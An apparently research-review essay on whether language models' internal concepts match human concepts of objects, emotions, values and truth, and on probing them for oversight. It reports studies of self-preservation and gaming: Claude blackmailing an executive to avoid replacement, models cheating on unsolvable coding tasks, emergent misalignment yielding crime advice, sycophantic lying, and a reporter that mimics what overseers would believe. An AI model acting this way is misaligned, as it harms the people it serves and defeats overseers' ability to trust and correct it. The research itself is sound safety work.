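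Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 images, each with a matching text. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the texts. If both represent the same reality, two images that the vision model represents similarly should have texts that the language model also represents similarly. The vision and language models agreed more as the language models became more capable.

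Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's width and depth can each raise its similarity score without any real agreement. Width affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares whole arrangements, much as correlating two similarity matrices does. CKA should be zero for unrelated networks, but it grows roughly with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of values in each activation and $n$ is the number of items. In this experiment, the ratio went as high as 8. Depth matters because nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers try every pair and report the best score. Two 30-layer networks offer 900 pairs, and the best of 900 meaningless scores will look better than the best of the 100 from two 10-layer networks.

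Their correction is to shuffle the texts, so that a photo of a dog might go with a paragraph about a bridge, and run the whole analysis again, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance alone can produce. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is a score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, then for measures with a maximum of 1 the corrected score is

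$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a score of 0.40 falls to 0.14 if shuffled data reach 0.30.

The corrected results depended on what the measure compares. The correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 with CKA, but stayed at about 0.85 with nearest-neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues also found that the models' representations matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart they were. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods but not on the same overall arrangement.

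Later papers dispute how far this weakens the original hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker but isn't zero. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that applying the correction to the best pair of layers can itself make the global trend disappear, so that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but acknowledges that different measures give inconsistent results.

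*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer language models, where it had also been in doubt, provided the captions are clean and informative. But agreement between a vision model and a language model is still well below agreement between two models of the same type.

The resemblance between network and human concepts is best supported for which concepts are close neighbours, but this agreement has limited value for retargeting. Jewellers, gemmologists and presumably any network trained on text about either stone would place zirconia close to diamond, yet they could still disagree about which stones count as diamonds.

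### Are the shared concepts the human ones?

Networks might share representations that mean nothing to people. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this on 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They gave each model 22,248 images of objects and broke its similarity matrix down into 50 dimensions. They scored each of the 8,100 dimensions by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

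The highest score was 0.54, so no dimension was fully shared. However, a perfect score is not a realistic benchmark, because repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave only 0.84. People who looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but only 4% of the most shared. The most shared dimensions were mostly about what things are, such as animals or food, rather than how they look.

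The concepts that networks share tend to be the ones people recognise, which is some of the best evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis in ordinary networks. Models with more shared dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across models. But the predictions were poor. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

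The dimensions that models shared less with humans contributed just as much to a model's similarity matrix as the ones they shared more. Mahner and colleagues used a method that can't separate overlapping features, so some of these dimensions may be mixtures of recognisable things. If they aren't, a large part of how these models arrange everyday objects has no human name, which is roughly what someone who expects alien concepts would predict.

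### Two networks that draw the same butterfly

A network can produce the right output for every input without having the internal structure a person would expect. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley studied tiny networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Every possible input is a pixel, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) explains that researchers can draw each internal unit as a picture in the same way.

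Some of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to make other networks reproduce the same pictures. One of these networks reproduced a butterfly perfectly, but its internal units formed irregular patches that didn't follow the butterfly's structure, including its symmetry, as the units in the Picbreeder network did.

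*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that changing a weight, one of the numbers that training adjusts, tends to alter a Picbreeder network's picture in a meaningful way, while the same kind of change in a trained copy produces incoherent results. In the butterfly copy, these changes often broke the symmetry, because the copy draws two matching wings without anything inside it that makes them match.

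This is a serious problem for retargeting if large models are similar, because developers would have no single place to edit, but it is unclear how similar they are. Each of these networks learned one picture, which it could fit piece by piece. A language model has to handle a huge variety of text, which should favour reusable structure. The orderly networks also came from a process in which people kept choosing pictures, so they don't show that training on the world alone would lead to order.

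Larger networks do show a milder kind of disorder. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. The direction from circle to square among red shapes may differ from the same direction among blue ones. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between the two, so that 1 means they are the same. If a probe learns to separate red squares from red circles, its error rate on blue shapes is roughly

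$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert$ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, $\sigma$ is how much the blue examples vary along the probe's direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert/2\sigma$ is 2, the error rate is about 2% when $\alpha=1$ and 16% when $\alpha=0.5$. Yang and colleagues report that networks in realistic settings seldom reach 1. A network may therefore represent "square" slightly differently depending on what else is true, even if it always gives the right answer.

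### The world or the data

Networks' concepts may resemble ours because the structure of the world leads learners to certain concepts, as Wentworth argues, or because we made their training data. People wrote the text, chose what to photograph, centred it in the frame and labelled it. A network that learned from this data would share many of our concepts even if many others could also describe the world.

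Several results fit the second explanation. Human labels directly teach category boundaries but not how broadly different things relate. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, models trained on these labels did best at category boundaries, and some of them did badly at the broader relations. Word2Vec recovered human categories about as well as a modern language model does, just by learning which words appear near each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) finds that models trained only to predict text develop representations that predict human judgments and match patterns of brain activity. This shows how much of our conceptual structure a network can get from text, which already contains that structure.

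Models trained only on text also seem to lack what text leaves out. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people's ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features that don't depend on the senses or movement and badly on those that do. This is consistent with Wentworth's view, because he expects an agent to learn only the abstractions that its data reveal. The result therefore doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

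Other results are harder to explain by human labels. DINO models learn without labels or captions, though still from photographs that people took. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, they were the best of the untreated models on both broadly different things and things from one category. Mahner and colleagues have stronger evidence. They found that vision models with more shared dimensions better predicted activity in a part of the macaque brain that recognises objects, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. This evidence is stronger because macaques don't read or look through photo collections, but their eyes and brains are much like ours, and the pictures showed objects that matter to people.

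Changing the training data also gave mixed results. Seven models of the same design, trained on different web collections, had very similar scores for shared dimensions, but people had put all of those images online. In a separate group, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored 0.10 to 0.11. Variety helps, but we can't tell from this comparison whether people have to select the varied images.

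The reason a network's concept matches a human one affects how far a developer who wants to retarget a language model can trust the match on new cases. If the structure of the world makes a concept natural to learn, networks should tend to apply it as we would, even to things nobody has written about. There is less reason to expect this if the match comes from the training data, which don't cover those cases.

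To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove people's choices from the training data while still drawing the data from the same world. They could train one network on video from cameras that nobody aims, with no text or labels, and another of the same design on photographs that people chose to take of the same surroundings. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines a related case, convergence between networks that learn to predict how an action will change a situation. Such predictions don't require human categories, although people may still have chosen the situations the networks learn from.

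Both networks would need to see an equally wide variety of things, because otherwise a poor result could mean only that the cameras had recorded a lot of empty road. Researchers would then compare each network with people's odd-one-out judgments, correcting for chance. If the network trained on unchosen video matched people as well as the other network, shared data could not explain the match, and Wentworth's explanation would be much stronger. If it learned to predict its surroundings well but matched people much less closely, then most of the agreement in today's networks probably comes from people choosing the training data.

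## Whether concepts of values and intentions match as well as concepts of objects

A match between human and model concepts of birds and furniture is weak evidence of a match for values and intentions, which are the concepts developers would want as targets. Anyone can check a network's concept of a tree by looking at trees, but intentions can't be seen, and two people who watch the same action may disagree about what the person doing it wanted.

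Wentworth has suggested human mimicry, or doing what a person would do in the same position, as a possible target alongside human values, the user's intention and corrigibility. He guessed that mimicry, like intention, would be easier than values to express in a model's own concepts, but he expected that it would take many experiments to find out.

### Four possible targets

The candidate concepts differ in how reflective they are (how much their boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings), how much they help a model predict text, and how easily people could check them.

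| Target | Dependence on the model's own internals | Use in predicting text | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mimicry | Very little | Constant | Compare the model's choices with what people do |
| User intention | Little, but it depends on the user's mind | Frequent, wherever someone asks for something | Ask the user before and after |
| Human values | Moderate, if the model has to extend them to new cases | Frequent but indirect | Surveys and choices, for present values only |
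| Corrigibility | Heavy | Rare | Try to correct the model |

Mimicry looks best in the table because learning to predict human text is already close to learning to mimic people. But it is less attractive as a goal. The text contains fraudsters as well as nurses, so developers would have to specify which person to mimic, and a faithful mimic couldn't solve problems that no person can solve.

A model needs some concept of intention to predict how people will react to what they get. For example, someone who asks for a short summary and receives four pages will probably complain. Intentions are also narrower than values, because a user only needs a view about the task at hand to have one. But users can only report the consequences they notice.

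Corrigibility is the hardest of the four. Text contains many people who accept correction, but most do so to keep a job or get a good mark, and may stop once that reason disappears. A model could learn obedience under supervision from these examples instead, and this would pass most tests a supervisor can run. Yudkowsky's description of corrigibility as heavily reflective also seems right, because whether a model is hiding something from its developers depends partly on what the model itself knows.

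Wentworth's ranking is therefore plausible, but it rests on arguments like these. The best recent experiments study closely related concepts: what kind of character is speaking, what someone feels, and which moral concern is involved.

### A villain inside GPT-4o

A model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer sometimes begins to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

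To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units. They picked the 1,000 units whose activity rose most after this kind of training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected its behaviour most. They named the strongest one "toxic persona". Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the retrained models. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

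Other models contain similar features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models' rate of such answers almost back to normal.

The name "toxic persona" came from the researchers and another OpenAI model, o3, which looked at the passages that activated the feature most. The name was not based on a comparison with how people sort characters, and the evidence suggests a concept narrower than "evil". The passages were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters, including two wartime pilots joking about shooting at mansions. Steering towards the feature made the model's answers sound like a comic villain and produced more illegal recommendations, but no more factual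 errors.

Most of the other nine features had labels related to sarcasm or fiction. One of them, for understatement, tended to become active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. GPT-4o therefore seems to represent bad behaviour partly by the sort of character who would be speaking. That representation suits a cartoonish villain, but a model might still give harmful advice politely after a developer removed the villain character.

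Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the sources of the features with causal effects, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This finding supports Wentworth's view that human concepts are worth learning because they help predict people, and it explains why the model's concept of a bad character might follow the conventions of fiction.

### Emotions that affect behaviour

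In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. For each emotion, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. They then averaged Claude's activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left one direction per emotion.

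Steering the model along these directions had large effects on its behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly along the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and steering it equally in the opposite direction lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with no honest solution, the rate of cheating ranged from about 5% with the strongest steering against desperation to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it. In one steered example, the model cheated but its writing showed no sign of desperation.

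Because Claude wrote the stories, the directions reflect its idea of each emotion. To compare its ideas with people's, Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier study in which people rated 45 of the same emotions. The main axis along which the directions varied correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people found each emotion, and the second at 0.66 with how intense they found it. The researchers weren't surprised, since even simple word vectors might show the same pattern. The two axes account for only 41% of the variation among the directions. They wouldn't distinguish fear from anger, for example, if people rated the two as equally unpleasant and intense.

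Human emotions also belong to someone and can last. Someone sad about a divorce is still sad while discussing the weather, but the emotion directions in Claude track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no lasting record of a character's mood, though they think the model may store one in some other form. In another test, a user says they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and the "terrified" direction becomes more active than it does for a safe dose. That is a reasonable assessment of an overdose, but a developer would be wrong to read it as the user's own feeling.

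*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) criticises the claim that Claude has "functional emotions". It argues that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent ones in Claude. It also argues that human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's directions only modulate its output. This is a good reason to doubt that the directions play the same role in Claude as emotions do in people. The argument matters less for retargeting, because a model could correctly identify despair in people without having anything like despair itself.

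### Moral concerns in ordinary posts

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared models with people more directly. Their study drew on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short written scenarios to find a direction for each foundation, then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled, without giving the models the labels.

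The study included seven base models, which had learned only to predict text. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated the relevant posts from material about mere social norms. But the separation was modest, from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of $d$ standard deviations means that a relevant post scores higher than a comparison text with probability

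$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is about 55% for the smallest gap and 69% for the largest. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers also reported the layer where each gap was largest, which tends to flatter the result.

Steering worked better. Pushing along a direction changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way, and roughly in proportion to the push, in 68 of 70 combinations, which now included models with further training. The models therefore have directions that roughly correspond to human moral categories and affect what the models write. Base models already have these directions, which also supports the claim in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that such concepts arrive early enough to shape a model's motives.

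But Yu and colleagues kept only posts with a single label that people had assigned with high confidence. This made the experiment cleaner but removed the borderline posts, where a distorted concept would be most likely to show.

### Where the judgments part

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a simple way to find harder cases. The researchers changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios while keeping the wording almost the same. For instance, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him".

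People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves. When "things for themselves" became "food for their children", the average fell to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rating rose from 3.70 to 3.81. People disagreed a lot about the second version, with a standard deviation of 2.34, so there was no single human verdict to match. The model's answers had a standard deviation of only 0.06, which suggests that it had missed whatever people were disagreeing about. GPT-4o-mini was small even by 2024 standards, and larger models may not make this mistake.

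A subtler difference appears in several larger models. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had already rated the doctor's character and motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer as simulated people with matching ages, genders and student status.

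In the comparison with the smaller group, people rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher when the doctor reported the fraud, and all five models also rated it higher. But people's ratings of the doctor's desire to help others were almost unchanged (−0.01), while the models' ratings rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People's ratings of the doctor's desire to harm a colleague rose by 0.66 points, while the changes in the models' ratings ranged from −0.38 to +0.49. Comparing only the character ratings would have missed this disagreement about motives.

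This result is a problem for mimicry as a target, at least in its simplest form, because the prompts asked the models to answer as particular people. But it may not show what the models have learned about people. Developers had trained them to be pleasant assistants, which could make them describe motives generously even if some internal pattern correctly predicts human suspicion. Wu and Dreher list this training and the way models use rating scales among several possible causes, but their data can't separate them.

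The study is only indirect evidence about user intention, because it measures whether models attribute the same motives as onlookers do, and onlookers can be wrong. A developer would want the model to identify what the user actually wants, even when most people would guess something else.

More capable models don't obviously match human concepts of values better. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a moral foundations survey to models from most major developers. Their answers differed from one another's and from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. With pictures and captions, by contrast, more capable models tended to agree more. The survey, however, measures which moral concerns a model endorses in its answers, and a model could understand loyalty well while giving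 it little weight. Companies also train their assistants to have different characters, which could produce the same trend.

### Said, pursued and endorsed

Even a model that judged the doctor exactly as people do might have the wrong concept of human values, because "what people value" can mean several things. Suppose someone says they want to read more, spends most evenings watching television, and would decide after a month of honest thought that they really miss company. An AI could serve the values they state by giving them books, the values their behavior suggests by giving them better television, or the values they would hold after reflection by giving them a dinner invitation.

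In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant argued that the idea of aligning an AI with human values is incoherent, because people's actions tend to reveal very different goals from the values they proclaim. Someone replied that stated values still help to predict people, who use them to understand themselves and act partly on that self-image, even when it is inaccurate. The first participant accepted that a superintelligence would understand all this, but doubted that either what we think we want or what we would endorse on reflection is coherent enough to apply to circumstances far outside human experience. If that doubt is justified, a model could represent every version of our values correctly and still have no definite goal to pursue in a very unfamiliar future.

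Most of the evidence so far is about what people say. People report their own moral views in questionnaires, and they give their opinions of others when they label Reddit posts or rate the doctor. The persona and emotion experiments are closer to what people pursue, since the directions change what the model does as well as what it says. But the actions are those of an AI assistant, and the researchers compared its emotion concepts with people's ratings of emotions, not with the choices people make when they feel desperate.

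None of these studies measures what people would endorse on reflection. Researchers could start by asking people about difficult moral cases, giving them the best arguments on each side and a month to consider them, and then asking again. They could then look for a pattern in the model that predicts the second answers better than it predicts the first, including for people who changed their minds. Ideal reflection would still require far more than a month of thought.

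User intention has the same problem to a lesser degree. What a user types, what they are trying to achieve, and what they would approve of after seeing all the consequences can all differ. The first two are much easier to check than anything comparable for values, which is another reason to think Wentworth ranked the targets correctly.

### A test for Yudkowsky and Wentworth

Wentworth narrowed his disagreement with Yudkowsky when he answered the point about "easy to understand" a year and a half after their original exchange. He said that of course an AI wouldn't use this concept internally the way a person does. He wasn't confident, but he thought "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict people. Retargeting could use this second concept if it is accurate and short enough.

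To test this, researchers could choose concepts ranging from least to most reflective, such as "made of metal", "usable as a handle", "easy to understand" and "misleading". The concepts should be about equally common in text, and people should agree equally often about when each applies. Otherwise, "misleading" might match poorly only because people disagree about it. For each concept, researchers would use ordinary examples to find the pattern in the model that best matches it, and record how many features they needed to describe that pattern. They would then test the pattern on strange new cases that people had judged only after the model finished training.

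The best test cases for the concept "easy to understand" are passages that are easy for models and hard for people, or the reverse. A paragraph that switches between five languages, for example, might be easy for a language model and unreadable to most people. Researchers could give readers a short quiz on each passage instead of asking anyone to rate how easy it was. A pattern inside the model that tracks the readers' scores would be close to the human concept. If it tracks the model's own errors instead, the concept depends on the model's internals, as Yudkowsky would expect.

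If Yudkowsky's graded claim is right, accuracy should fall and descriptions should get longer towards the reflective end of the series. If the problem also gets worse with capability, both trends should be steeper in stronger models. If Wentworth is right, accuracy and description length should change little across the series for concepts that help to predict people.

Good results on today's language models would give only limited support to Wentworth's view of later ones. These models learn from human writing, but Wentworth expected about one more advance as big as the transformer, the design behind them, before the systems he worries about most, and those systems might learn in some other way. A steep fall in accuracy would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since it would mean that even a model trained on human writing had failed to learn these concepts well.

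## Telling the intended concept from others that correlate with it

Even if a model contains a faithful concept of what its user wants, developers have to distinguish it from any others in the model that agree with it on ordinary cases. They usually try to do so by training a probe on cases that people have labelled.

If two concepts disagree on a share $d$ of cases, the probability that $n$ random examples include none that separates them is

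$$(1-d)^n.$$

If two concepts differ on 0.1% of examples ($d=0.001$), a developer with 1,000 examples ($n=1{,}000$) has a 37% chance of having no evidence about which of the two a probe has found. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 examples.

One example on which the intended concept and its correlate differ may not be enough to tell them apart, because people sometimes mislabel examples. Suppose the two concepts differ on only one of a thousand examples, which is labelled correctly, and ten of the others are mislabelled. The intended concept matches 990 of the labels and the correlate matches 989, so the intended concept fits only slightly better.

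More random examples help eliminate rival concepts if $d$, the fraction of cases on which a rival disagrees with the intended concept, isn't too small. Even if every one of the 34 million units in Anthropic's largest dictionary were a rival with $d = 0.001$, the expected number that fit 21,000 correct labels would be 34 million times $0.999^{21{,}000}$, or about 0.03.

But $d$ depends on where the examples come from. In the jeweller's original stock, the lattice concept and the sparkle concept never disagree, so $(1-d)^n$ is 1 however large $n$ gets. If half the stock were zirconia, a handful of stones would be enough to tell the two concepts apart. Developers don't have to choose examples at random, and one who suspected that a model had learned the sparkle concept could test it on a zirconia. To do that, they must have thought of the correlate and have a reliable way to tell which stones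 are diamonds.

The need for reliable labels causes the most trouble. People label the cases they can judge, so labelled data leave out the cases where their judgment would fail. Those cases could be common when the model is used, especially if it optimizes for something, because optimization leads it to cases where the intended concept and a correlated one differ.

### What is true and what an observer would believe

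*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the intended concept is what is true and the correlate is what a human observer would believe. People may be unable to rule out this correlate however many labels they collect. The philosopher's recorded verdicts in the quantum-field example were a similar correlate, but the observer's beliefs can be a correlate even when the AI doesn't have a strange model of physics.

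In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and reject plans that seem to end badly. Many plans are too complicated for them to follow, so they might approve one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

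If the predictor predicts the video correctly because it has inferred that a robber will tamper with the camera, its internal state must contain information about the tampering. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

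At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these right. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the room. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the plan and the video. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so $d$ is zero in the training data. They differ when the diamond is gone but the video looks fine, which is when the developers wanted a reporter.

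Labeling mistakes make the intended concept harder to identify, because the labels record what people concluded. If people mislabel ten of a thousand scenarios, the human simulator can fit all thousand labels, but the direct translator fits only 990.

Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions with unambiguous answers. One such question is whether the diamond has left the building, which doesn't depend on how pure a stone must be to count as a diamond. The problem would therefore remain even if everyone agreed about borderline cases.

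"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't claim that training will usually produce the human simulator. It rejects a training strategy if its authors can describe any plausible situation in which the strategy fails. They think it is also plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. Looking up the diamond's position might also take less computation than reproducing a person's reasoning. That argument is fair for an AI that has only modelled vaults, but weaker for a language model, which learned to predict what people write and may already represent what they would believe.

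### Early probes for truth

Researchers have studied an easier version of this problem using ordinary statements of fact. People can correctly label thousands of these as true or false, and can write statements that separate truth from some of its correlates.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods of probing language models for truth and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, classifiers that had learned to recognise true statements failed when the statements contained the word "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) later presented evidence that language models represent truth along a direction, and that probes for it carry over to new topics and sentence structures.

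In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked at how this failure changes from layer to layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

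From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements without "not". But up to about the tenth layer, they scored close to 0 on statements with "not", which means they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. A probe would do this if it had learned whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth on every statement in the training data but is the opposite of truth on every negated statement. Such a probe would correctly give "Paris is in France" a high score, but it would give "Paris is not in Australia" a low score, although the statement is true, because Paris and Australia don't belong together.

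Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model represents truth with two directions, a general one that separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not", and another that reverses when they do. Poulis and colleagues found both, in proportions that vary by layer. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounts for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominates. The model therefore contained the right concept, but a developer who chose an early layer because the probe did so well there would have picked out the direction that reverses.

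Even in the later layers, no single truth direction works for every kind of statement. For arithmetic, or statements about how many of five cities are in Germany, a probe can separate true from false only at later layers. Probes trained on simple facts soon fail as these tasks require more steps. Asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changes the direction, and can make probes generalise better on simple facts. Poulis and colleagues studied models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better on the harder tasks.

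### Searching for truth without labels

Since labels only record what people believe, Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's knowledge without them. In their method, contrast-consistent search, researchers turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises the sum over all questions of

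$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is zero if either probability is zero, so it penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5. Burns and colleagues expected few things in a model other than knowledge to fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a perfect score on the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. The probe outputs $p^+$, the probability that "yes" is the correct answer, and $p^-$, the probability that "no" is. One term of the loss penalizes the two probabilities for not summing to 1, and the other penalizes the smaller one for being above 0. A probe could output $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for every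 question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms would then be zero for every question, even though the probe tracks the number of letters rather than truth.

The proof shows that such a probe can exist, but not that training would find it, so the paper also reports experiments. One used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the word "Banana" added to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

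In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion attributed to someone called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. In a third experiment, Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies. She always got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, where the prompt didn't state her answer, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

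Alice is a small version of the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe that seems to track her stated opinion might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. This explanation doesn't work for the third experiment, because the prompt didn't state her opinion about the new text.

Farquhar and colleagues also expect future methods to have the same problem, because the beliefs of any sensible person are roughly consistent and will satisfy most consistency tests that knowledge satisfies. They doubt that a model has so few features that pass these tests that researchers could list them and find the one representing the model's own knowledge. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people is useful for predicting text on the internet. They are probably right about language models, which makes a search without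 labels a poor way to tell the model's view from its representation of someone else's.

Consistency tests can rule out some probes that seem to detect a model's beliefs. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) puts an affirmed or negated premise before a statement and checks whether the probe's judgments of the two are consistent. If they aren't, the probe hasn't found anything that should be called a belief. Even if they are, the belief might belong to someone other than the model, such as a character in the text.

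An ordinary supervised probe, trained on labels, worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Labelling is difficult when the model knows something the labellers don't.

### Recent tests of truth probes

Two papers from 2025 seem to contradict each other about how far supervised truth probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that they generalise well, while *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* finds that probes trained on one task often fail on another, and that probes for different tasks mostly point in quite different directions. Part of the explanation is how different the tasks are. According to Poulis and colleagues, the first paper found strong generalisation when a statement changed in a simple logical way, but weaker generalisation to harder sets of questions.

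*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both findings can be right because a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality. Its main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

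They then built two kinds of case that separate truth from what someone else believes or expects. In the first, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user now wanted false statements, they counted true ones as lies.

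The probes that did well on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these cases. On the second kind of case, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0, because the labels are the reverse of the literal truth, and a probe for doing what the user expects should score close to 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither. The ordinary statements did not reveal this, because each was true exactly when a well-informed user would expect the model to make it.

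In the sycophancy result, the model may have changed its mind instead of lying. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A, that is some evidence for A. If the model did change its mind, a probe that scored A as true would be measuring its view correctly. Ying and colleagues assume in their labels that the model's first answer is what it really believes, and there is no independent way to check this.

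They also found that sycophancy is closer to other kinds of falsehood in base models than in the chat models trained from them. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but about 0.6 in the chat versions. A developer who tested a probe before this further training would therefore have to test it again.

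A single probe trained on all the data, including both kinds of lie, did well on everything. So a general direction exists, and training on narrower sets had failed to find it. This helps people who can label examples of every relevant kind. But Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception might still evade a probe with very broad training, because the training data won't have included examples of it.

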